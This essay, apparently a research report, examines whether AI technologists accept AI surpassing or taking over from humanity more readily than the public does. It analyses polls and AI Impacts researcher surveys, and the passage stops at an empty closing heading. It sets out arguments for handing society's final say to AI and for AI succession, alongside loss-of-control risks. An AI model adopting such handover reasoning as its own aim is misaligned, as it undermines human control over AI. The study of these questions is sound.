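# Do Technologists Accept AI Surpassing Humanity More Than the Public Does?

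## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Many AI developers expect machines to outperform humans at nearly all mental work, and some expect this within a few years. They disagree about how much control humans should keep after that. In the autumn of 2026, a claim spread from specialist blogs to the mainstream press that people who build AI are more willing than the general public to see it take over from humanity.

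Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says it is mainstream among effective altruists, and extremely unpopular with the public, to believe that humanity should give some all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Williams considers it highly influential in AI safety research and at the leading AI companies, especially Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes three weeks of conversations in San Francisco, where many people saw yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Teslo puts support for handover in the AI safety community at 30 to 40 per cent. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball,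 head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. He later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were personal.

These are three different claims. Williams describes what people in AI want, Teslo what they rank above the alternatives, and Ball what they expect. Ball told the audience that people in the industry share the view because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. The same respondents' answers could support Ball's claim and contradict Williams's.

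It matters who is right because the builders' choices affect everyone. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 67 per cent viewed an AI-run future negatively and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Anthropic's head of alignment puts the probability of human extinction above ten per cent. Teslo objects that a small, like-minded group is asking everyone else to run that risk for a future most of them do not want. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) likewise accuses the companies of acting without the people's consent. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of the companies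 and of national governments, to decide how fast development goes.

Not everyone thinks public opinion should settle whether to hand control to AIs. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that on several plausible moral views, a way of making decisions is good if it produces good decisions, whether or not the public takes part. Someone who holds such a view can accept that technologists and the public differ as much as claimed, and still deny that this counts against a handover.

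The remedy also depends on the answer. If technologists want AI to take over and the public does not, the public needs a way to overrule them. If technologists dislike the prospect nearly as much as everyone else and carry on because they think nobody can stop, they need a way to stop together. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Teslo telling a reporter that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them.

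### Scenarios that are easy to confuse

In the mildest of the disputed futures, AI is only **more capable** than humans. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, calls the full version of this high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better than human workers. Greater capability alone would not determine who governs. A cabinet could take advice from systems that understand economics better than any minister and still leave the vote to the ministers. Ball urges people to use AI to expand their own abilities, and rejects what the lecture called "the forfeiture of human primacy".

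**Handover**, which some writers call "handoff", means that humans survive but deliberately give AI the final say over society's direction. It is easily confused with ordinary delegation, and that confusion was part of the November 2026 dispute over Anthropic's intentions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees thought humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, separated the question of machines governing people from that of machines doing more work on their own. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction using a coding session, in which the user already leaves many decisions to the AI. Letting software drive a car or rewrite a program is delegation, however good the software, but it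 would be handover to let software decide what the roads and programs are for with no human able to overrule it.

**Disempowerment** means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they agreed to it. A handover is therefore disempowerment only if people cannot revoke it. Bentham's Bulldog, who favours handover, compares it to representative democracy, in which citizens already pass power to people they elect. The comparison fits only revocable handovers, since voters can dismiss a government.

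Humans could also be disempowered without anyone deciding that they should be. AI systems could take on more and more of the work of companies, courts and ministries until people lose the leverage that their labour and their place in institutions used to give them. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that take moral arguments seriously to make most high-stakes decisions, once there is evidence that they are aligned (that they have no hidden aims of their own) and they have a record of good decisions where less is at stake. The same author worries about a future in which amoral, profit-maximising AIs end up with most of the world's resources. Humans are no longer in charge in either future, so if a survey item asked only whether it would be acceptable for humans to lose control, this author would have to give the same answer for both.

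**Succession** means that AI replaces humanity as the main bearer of civilisation, with or without human extinction, and successionism is the view that this would be good or acceptable. In a well-known early quarrel on the subject, Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to digital life. Whether succession seems acceptable depends heavily on the details, as the blogger Scott Alexander shows with two stories in the Astral Codex Ten essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In one, AIs with recognisable hopes and their own art live alongside humans for a while and then settle the galaxy, while humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the other, an AI with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander can imagine accepting a future like the first but regards the second as a catastrophe. The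 essay's conditions for accepting succession include that the AIs are conscious, are separate individuals instead of one hive mind, and are curious about things that serve no further goal. Alexander would also be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not impose it by force, for the same reason that Alexander would resist an alien fleet that came to exterminate humanity, however advanced the aliens were.

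**Extinction** is the death of all humans, and it can happen with or without succession. In the story where humans stay on Earth, succession happens but humanity survives. In the paperclip story everyone dies, and it is hard to say that anything worth calling civilisation continues. A few people accept even extinction. Teslo cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that treats humanity's displacement as the fulfilment of its purpose, and reports overhearing people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Teslo adds that successionism does not seem common, even in San Francisco, and that most people there want humanity to survive. The word "takeover" in a poll or headline could refer to nearly any of these futures, and a respondent may well approve of one and be horrified by another.

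### What a survey can ask

Even with the scenario fixed, researchers can ask how likely it is, how good it would be, whether the respondent wants it, and what policy the respondent backs. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

A forecast question asks how likely an outcome is. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human…* (2026) asks whether that possibility is realistic or unrealistic. Someone who answers "realistic" may be terrified of it or at peace with it, and the answer does not show which.

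An evaluation question asks how good or bad an outcome would be. It must specify the outcome, or the answers will also depend on respondents' forecasts. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) requires both a forecast and an evaluation, because respondents have to guess which effects AI will have before they can grade them. Two people who would grade every possible future identically can therefore give opposite answers. The Blue Rose item on an AI-run future separates the two better, because it describes the future and asks respondents only to judge it. Questions about worry also mix forecasts with evaluations. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of respondents concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but some of them may have thought the threat probable, while others thought it improbable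 but dreadful.

A preference question asks whether the respondent wants an outcome or would accept it. Of the four kinds of question, this one is closest to the claim being tested, and its answers depend most on what the respondent imagines would happen otherwise.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Majorities of both groups lean towards restraint, but their answers to these policy questions don't show that they hold the same view of handover. Someone who supports handover but insists on years of testing first could vote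 for a slowdown, and a firm opponent of handover could vote against one for fear that a less careful country would develop such systems first.

### Resignation

Some people accept an outcome because they think every better one is out of reach, and their answers to preference questions can look exactly like approval. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies and their leaders are close to this position, knowing that handover is deeply unwanted and not a good solution but having no better plan. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how ideologies spread, predicts that successful ideologies will present humanity's replacement as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable." A survey has to measure these attitudes separately, because a person may find something inevitable and loathe it.

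Resignation can arise from a forecast alone. Suppose two people both give a future under human control 100 points, handover 40 and extinction 0. They differ only about the chance that an attempt to keep control of superintelligent AI would succeed, where failure means extinction. One puts it at 50 per cent, so the attempt is worth 50 points on average, more than the 40 for handover, and this person opposes handover. The other puts it at 10 per cent, so the attempt is worth only 10 points on average, and this person supports handover. If human control is worth *c*, handover *h* and the chance of success is *p*, a person who reasons this way backs handover whenever *p* × *c* is less than *h*. A successionist who rates AI's rule above human rule, so that *h* is greater than *c*, would choose handover even if human control were certain to work.

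Resigned people and successionists both choose handover when a survey's only other option is extinction. Adding a third option, in which humans safely keep control, separates the two groups.

### One employee, several answers

Teslo's *Handing over humanity* opens with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He expects humanity to be permanently disempowered under an AI that he hopes will be benevolent. He says he would prefer a different outcome, but he sees no other once superintelligence exists, and he does not believe anyone can now prevent superintelligence. He calls this future much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo thought he sounded resigned.

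| Question | The answer his words support |
|---|---|
| Once superintelligence exists, how likely are humans to lose control permanently? | Very likely |
| How good or bad would that be? | Better than extinction and worse than some other future; his words fix no point on a scale |
| Would you prefer it to a future in which humans stay in charge? | Almost certainly no |
| Would you accept it if the alternative were extinction? | Yes |
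| Should governments try to stop superintelligence? | Unclear, since he thinks stopping it is impossible |
| If pressing a button would stop AI from advancing, would you press it? | Unclear, but his belief that nobody can stop it no longer matters |

A pollster who asked him only the third question would count him as an opponent of disempowerment, like the majority of the public, while one who asked only the fourth would count him as accepting it, even though both had recorded his answers correctly.

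Leaving the alternative unstated does not help, because he and an ordinary respondent would probably assume different ones. Asked whether life under a benevolent AI ruler would be acceptable, he compares it with extinction and finds it tolerable. Someone who has never taken extinction seriously compares it with life today and says no. Their answers seem to show a difference in values, but much of that difference may come from answering different questions.

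Published polls use both of the question forms in the last two rows of the table. Blue Rose asked about a button, and 58 per cent of its respondents said they would press it. Respondents to that question can assume the button works, whereas those asked about government action have to judge whether the action would work. A fatalist could therefore say they would press the button and still call a pause pointless.

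He is one anonymous person in a writer's account of a conversation, so this is evidence that the position exists, but not that it is common. The label "permanent disempowerment" may not fit his view, because it is Teslo's description of the outcome, and the man's quoted words do not show whether he imagines people choosing to give up control or losing it.

### Who counts as a technologist

Technologists, in the broad sense, are people who build or study AI for a living. The word covers at least four groups. Published AI researchers have written papers for the field's conferences and journals. Many work at universities, and many study subjects that have little to do with superintelligence. Employees of leading AI companies include engineers and policy staff as well as researchers. AI safety workers try to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, in companies, charities, universities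 and government bodies. Executives and investors decide what the companies build and who pays for it. One person can belong to several groups. A safety researcher at Anthropic who publishes papers belongs to the first three.

There are reasons to expect the groups to differ. Ball told Mills that people in AI safety circles extremely commonly expect handover, though they disagree about whether it would be good. Those circles also include many of the people who worry most about extinction, and by the arithmetic above, a person who fears extinction has more reason to settle for handover. The most alarmed group could therefore be the most accepting. People within a single group also disagree. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both publicly oppose giving up human control, and Mowshowitz lists the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak among the opponents of handover.

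An average over all four groups depends mostly on how many people the survey reaches in each. In an invented example, 10 per cent of 20,000 published researchers accept handover, as do 30 per cent of 5,000 company employees, 40 per cent of 1,000 safety workers, and 20 per cent of 200 executives and investors, with nobody counted twice. Pooling everyone gives 15 per cent, while interviewing equal numbers from each group would give 25 per cent. Both are correct averages of the same opinions, but neither describes any of the four groups. The pooled figure also mainly reflects the researchers, while the executives and investors, who have the most power over what gets built, barely affect it.

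In its current form, the claim is about the groups Williams discusses, namely effective altruists, the safety community and the staff of AI companies. A survey that found hardly any support for handover among published researchers would not refute it, and strong support among safety workers would not show that the field as a whole shares that view.

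## What public polls find

Most Americans who answer polls do not want AI in charge. Their answers are hard to compare with those of technologists because pollsters have mostly asked the public how dangerous AI is, how fast it should develop and whether the government should regulate it. Very few have described a future in which AI governs and asked people what they think of it.

### The Blue Rose poll

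Blue Rose Research came closest in November 2026, with the survey that Teslo reported. The firm chose its respondents to represent American adults, and it left out futures in which everybody dies. In the survey, 67 per cent viewed an AI-run future negatively, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions. Legal rights for AI were the least popular idea, with 72 per cent against. A world without work was rejected by 65 per cent and welcomed by 20 per cent, while 15 per cent were unsure. Fewer people wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist (45 per cent) than would push the button to stop AI (58 per cent).

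Respondents evaluate an AI-run future in one item and state a preference in the items on who should decide and on living under superintelligent AI. The item on legal rights is about policy, and the button item falls between preference and policy.

The same respondents answered differently depending on how a question was phrased. The share who disliked an AI-run future was eight points higher than the share who rejected living in one, so some people may dislike the idea and still expect to put up with it. At least 13 per cent of respondents would push the button to stop AI from advancing but did not say that superintelligent agents should not exist. They may have been unsure about superintelligence, or they may want AI to stop advancing for another reason, such as concern for their jobs.

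Teslo reads the results as a rejection of AI "gone right", which holds only if respondents pictured such an AI. Teslo's summary gives each item as a short phrase, and a phrase like "run by superintelligent AI" doesn't specify whether the AI is benevolent, whether people chose it or whether they could remove it. The San Franciscans who rank handover above the alternatives have a benevolent AI in mind. Unless Blue Rose's full questions described one, some of the 67 per cent probably pictured a tyrannical one. The word "all" in the item on major decisions has the opposite effect, making support for AI rule look higher than it is. Someone who would let AI set interest rates, and nothing else, cannot agree that humans should make all major decisions, so not all of the 32 per cent who did not choose that answer support AI rule.

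Teslo credits the survey to Blue Rose itself, which had already taken a position on the politics of AI. In slides based on surveys from December 2025 and January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) argued that AI is "advancing faster than our politics can absorb", but also said that Americans are not wholly against it. The firm ran those surveys on online web panels, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires. Pollsters can adjust such samples for known imbalances, as Blue Rose did to represent registered voters in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025). They cannot correct for differences nobody has measured, such as panel members being unusually suspicious or fond of technology. If the November survey recruited people in the same way, the usual margin of error for 2,000 respondents, about two points, does not account for these unmeasured differences.

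An earlier Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work, and then asked what they would want in that world. Ramamurti concluded in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that Americans want the gains shared broadly and equally. People can hold that view and still reject such a world, as most respondents did in November. A survey that asked only how to divide the gains would have made them seem to accept that world.

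### What the September polls asked

The other polls that autumn came when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI, and warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September; The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September. AP-NORC, the polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll released its findings on 30 September. Around the same time, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed the 1,000 registered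 voters whose answers Mousicos describes.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Answer | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | Forecast |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | How much control humans would keep over superintelligent AI | 61% little or none | Forecast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | A possible threat to human survival from future AI | 73% concerned | Worry |
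| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worry | Worry |
| AP-NORC | Keeping AI under human control, as a government priority | About 80% extremely or very important | Policy |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | Pausing AI development or continuing it | 48% pause, 31% continue | Policy |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support | Policy |
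| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | Policy |

None of these questions is about whether people would accept AI rule. The AP-NORC question comes closest, and it has the best sample because NORC recruits its panel by random selection instead of relying on volunteers. Its margin of error is wider than the one stated for the Politico poll (2.9 points versus 2.2), but that does not make it the weaker survey, because the Politico figure assumes a perfectly random sample, which an online poll seldom has.

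The AP-NORC item has a different weakness. Respondents rated each priority separately and did not have to choose between them, so few would call human control unimportant. Still, they were not approving everything on the list. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that protecting workers scored about as high as human control, while only about half of respondents gave the top two ratings to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave them to competing with China. Even so, a cautious supporter of handover could sincerely call human control very important today.

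The public also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 per cent named humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent named autonomous AI agents. In the same poll, only 24 per cent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found most support for reasons against advanced AI that involved extinction, human enfeeblement or the concentration of power. An ordinary person asked about a world run by AI may well imagine one run by the company that owns the AI, while a safety researcher who favours handover usually has in mind a system that serves nobody in particular. If so, part of the measured gap between them would be a difference in how far they trust companies.

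The share of Americans who choose to stop AI depends on the other options they are given. Quinnipiac gave four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Politico offered only a pause or continued development, and 48 per cent chose the pause. Anyone who preferred a slowdown had to pick one of these or decline to answer. In Blue Rose's poll, 58 per cent chose the button, and in the Future of Life Institute's survey just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. CBS reported that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

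### Polls that ask about handing over power

The most direct question about handing control to AI was asked a year before the Blue Rose poll, and the answers look quite different. The Haskins Emerging Issues Center, part of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think-tank, published a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. According to Beliefnet, 41 per cent of respondents, and 55 per cent of conservatives, supported giving an advanced AI system the authority to control most public policy decisions. Some 36 per cent would give AI authority over individual rights. Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) reports that 35 per cent would give it authority over the world's largest militaries, and dates the interviews to 31 October to 2 November 2025.

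If Teslo is right that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours handover, that is no more than the share of young American voters who favour AI controlling most policy decisions. For several reasons, this doesn't show that the public accepts handover as readily as technologists do. The survey left out everyone over 39. Voters who let AI control most policy decisions might also keep the power to take that authority back, so AI would not have the final say over society's direction. And a question about public policy invites a comparison with politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI. People with so little faith in elected officials could prefer AI to Congress but not to humans in general.

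Young people also appear more accepting of AI on some questions than on others. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more likely than those over 60 to worry about how fast AI is developing. Yet if the Haskins figures are sound, young people are also the age group most willing to give AI the powers of government.

Pollsters have mostly asked about AI succession indirectly. The Future of Life Institute reports that when it asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI, "replacement" was among the strongest. Rating a reason on a list takes less conviction than raising it unprompted, and the poll did not count the people who would welcome replacement. They would be hard to count even with a direct question, because careless answers can outnumber those of a small minority. If 2 per cent of the public approved of AI replacing humanity, and one respondent in ten picked "approve"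 or "disapprove" at random, the measured approval would be almost 7 per cent, and most of it would come from random answers.

Evidence from outside the United States is even thinner. A survey of 60 countries reported by TIME (2026) found that 52 per cent of respondents would rather live in a world of guaranteed jobs, while 39 per cent preferred guaranteed income. That fits Americans' dislike of a world without work, but it does not address who governs. The survey also had only slightly more than 1,000 respondents, an average of fewer than 20 per country.

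Older surveys are useful mainly as history. In 2018 a national survey (Zhang, 2019) asked Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. According to AI Impacts, 5 per cent expected an extremely good outcome, 21 per cent a good one on balance, 21 per cent a neutral one, 22 per cent a bad one on balance and 12 per cent an extremely bad one, possibly including human extinction, while 18 per cent did not know. High earners, men and people with experience in technology were more supportive of developing such machines. This is an early hint that technologists are more accepting than the public, although far more people have experience in technology than build AI.

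The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to non-human minds, ran its AI, Morality, and Sentience survey in 2021 and 2023. In the 2023 round, 38 per cent of American respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI. In the Blue Rose poll, 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI, so at most 28 per cent supported them. Opinion may have hardened in the three years between the polls, but the wording also differed. People asked about "sentient" AI are being asked to imagine a machine with feelings, and without that word many would picture a chatbot. In the 2023 round, 63 per cent also favoured banning AI smarter than humans, so sympathy for sentient AI did not extend to letting AI surpass humans.

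### Opinions formed on the spot

Many respondents have probably never thought about these questions. Public First asked Americans whether trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. Only 23 per cent said yes, and 44 per cent had not known that leading AI companies were trying. In Blue Rose's January slides, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March how AI would affect the country over ten years. Seventeen per cent expected a positive effect, 42 per cent expected a negative one, and 41 per cent gave neither answer.

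Even people who call extinction from AI likely may not be much troubled by it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In it, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but ranked at least two other issues above AI. Either they consider extinction too distant or too far beyond their control to vote on, or they had not formed a belief and simply picked the answer that sounded sensible. Both explanations should lower confidence in what the same people say about AI government.

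The figures for extinction vary widely. In Jain's poll, 27 per cent chose "likely". Politico's 63 per cent comprised 17 per cent who called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20 per cent who called the risk significant and 26 per cent who called it moderate. Futurism's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent saw very little risk or none. A YouGov poll of March 2025, cited by the Future of Life Institute, found 37 per cent concerned that AI could end the human race. Opinion could have changed over those eighteen months, but the wording of the questions could also produce such differences without any change in opinion. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could truthfully call the risk moderate and extinction unlikely, and so would count as alarmed in Politico's poll but not in Jain's.

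Results on general attitudes to AI vary just as much between pollsters. NBC News found 26 per cent of registered voters favourable to AI and 46 per cent negative, in interviews conducted between 27 February and 3 March and reported by The Washington Times (2026). *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that the polling firm HarrisX found 56 per cent favourable and 36 per cent unfavourable in July. Only 8 per cent of HarrisX's voters took neither side, against 28 per cent of NBC's, so the two firms probably treated undecided people differently. That cannot explain the whole gap, because NBC's favourable share would have reached only 54 per cent even if every undecided voter had favoured AI. Opinion is unlikely to have swung that far in four months when most other polls moved the opposite way. The remaining explanations are differences in the samples, the exact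 wording and the questions that came before.

People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 59.4 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should not be crossed, and 65.9 per cent agreed that it will allow humanity to push beyond its current limits. If the same people answered both items, at least a quarter agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, and many people surely hold both, but a poll that included only the hopeful statement would have made the public look enthusiastic.

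Asking a similar question again can show how much a poll result depends on its wording. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities did this by asking 2,444 American adults questions modelled on a recent YouGov poll, covering a pause on AI research, extinction risk and whether AI would do more harm than good. Pollsters have now asked similar questions about worry and regulation for years, but they have almost never repeated questions about AI rule. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (2026), a long compilation of American polls, includes Politico and Gallup surveys on, for example, whether the risks outweigh the benefits, how fast AI is moving and whether young people feel excited, hopeful or angry.

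### Does the wish for human control survive rewording?

So far, the public has continued to object to AI being in charge, even as more people use it. About 80 per cent in the AP-NORC poll rated human control extremely or very important for the government, and 68 per cent in the Blue Rose poll wanted humans to make all major decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which reports research led by the university, shows that people are far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about people's lives than with AI as a tool. The share of American adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent.

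People show the same reluctance when asked about trust. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Five per cent said a great deal and 18 per cent a fair amount, while 64 per cent said not much or not at all. Thirty-two per cent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions. These are judgements of current AI, and someone who distrusts today's chatbots might feel differently about a system that had made good decisions for decades.

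Polls show much more clearly that most people oppose government by AI than how many would accept it. In Blue Rose's poll, at most 41 per cent did not reject living under superintelligent AI, and some of them were surely undecided. If the undecided were as numerous as the 15 per cent who were unsure about a world without work, about 26 per cent would accept AI rule. In the Haskins survey, 41 per cent of younger voters supported letting AI make most policy decisions. A group of technologists with 30 per cent support for handover would therefore be close to the public in Blue Rose's poll, but more hesitant than the young voters in the Haskins survey.

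None of these polls made people choose between AI rule and something worse, the choice the resigned employee in Teslo's essay thought he faced. The Haskins question on the military came closest to offering a reason to say yes, because it proposed AI control of the largest armed forces "with the express purpose of reducing the number of people who die from war". Still, 56 per cent of these young voters opposed the idea, and 40 per cent opposed it strongly.

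## What surveys of AI researchers find

Published AI researchers are the easiest technologists to survey because conferences and journals print their names, which gives survey teams a list to sample from. No public list covers employees of AI companies, safety workers or investors. Two teams have surveyed thousands of published researchers. Most respondents were hopeful about AI on balance, though many of the hopeful ones also saw a real chance of catastrophe. Neither team has estimated how many would accept a future in which AI takes over.

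### Whom AI Impacts invited

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the longest series of these surveys. Grace (2017) reports in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that 355 machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey judged how high-level machine intelligence would turn out for humanity, while nearly four times as many did not answer. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 responded.

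The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger. The researchers added three more conferences and a journal, and collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15 per cent) responded.

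The team tried to limit nonresponse bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", to make people's feelings about extinction less likely to affect whether they answered. In a trial, invitees offered $50 responded substantially more often than those offered nothing, and the team then offered the money to everyone. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Even so, within each group, people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

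The team showed each respondent a random selection of the questions to keep the questionnaire short, so some questions have only about 650 answers, although on average 96 per cent of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and announced its results as "coming soon", so the latest full results are from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

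### Dividing 100 per cent among five outcomes

The best-known question in the series asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. They then predict its overall long-run impact on humanity by dividing 100 per cent among five outcomes. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) lists these as "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

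Respondents to the 2023 survey divided probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents put some probability on both extremes.

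The median probability that respondents gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent. The mean was 9 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures. Of the respondents, 38 per cent put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and one in ten put it at 25 per cent or more.

Because "extremely bad" might include outcomes much milder than extinction, the team also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of this question, chosen at random.

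| What respondents gave a probability for | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad impact, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 14% | 9% | 5% in both years |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% in both years |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% in both years |
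| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | 14.4% | 5% |

In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or higher to each of these three versions. The widely quoted range of 38 to 51 per cent also includes the 38 per cent from the five-outcome question.

In the table, respondents asked about extinction caused by a failure to control AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction caused by AI advances in general, which is inconsistent because the first is one case of the second. Separate groups answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that mentioning a loss of control made the danger easier to imagine. Respondents' timelines depended even more on wording. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put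 the full automation of all occupations at 2116, although the two milestones are almost the same.

These wording effects make it hard to say whether researchers have become more worried. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share who gave such outcomes at least an even chance rose from 3 per cent in 2016 to 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent and the share giving at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent, but answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years barely changed. If researchers had become less worried over those fourteen months, those answers should have fallen too.

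### What the forecasts leave out

These questions, like the forecast questions in public polls, do not show how respondents feel about the outcome. A researcher appalled by a 10 per cent chance of extinction gives the same answer as one who considers it an acceptable risk for the sake of progress.

The five-outcome question does require respondents to judge which futures are good, which makes the answers harder to interpret. Two researchers could both be certain that humans will hand control to a benevolent AI and live comfortably under it. If one considers this a fine result for humanity and the other considers it a humiliation, the first would assign all their probability to the two good outcomes and the second to the two bad ones, even though they expect the same future. The 68 per cent who lean towards good outcomes could therefore include many supporters of handover, or hardly any.

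A successionist would be even harder to identify. The question is about the impact on humanity, and its example of an extremely bad impact is human extinction. A researcher who would be glad to see better minds replace humanity could consistently rate extinction "extremely bad", because it would be extremely bad for humanity.

The versions about extinction have a further problem because they combine it with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher might give extinction 2 per cent and an irrevocable but benign handover, which she would welcome, 30 per cent. She would answer 32 per cent if she counted the handover as severe disempowerment and 2 per cent if she did not. The higher answer would make her look like one of the most worried respondents. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and notes that some respondents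 wrote in other dangers.

Other questions in the 2023 survey come a little closer to measuring respondents' attitudes. Seventy per cent thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. More than half called the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting advanced AI to do what people want instead of exactly what they ask for, very important or among the most important in the field. These answers suggest that respondents were probably not relaxed about catastrophe. But they don't show which side of the handover dispute respondents were on, since opponents of handover want safe AI so that humans can stay in charge of it, and supporters want it because they intend to put it in charge.

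Respondents also rated how concerning eleven scenarios were, and 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings, like the public's answers about worry, mix forecasts with evaluations.

### Did the survey lean towards alarm?

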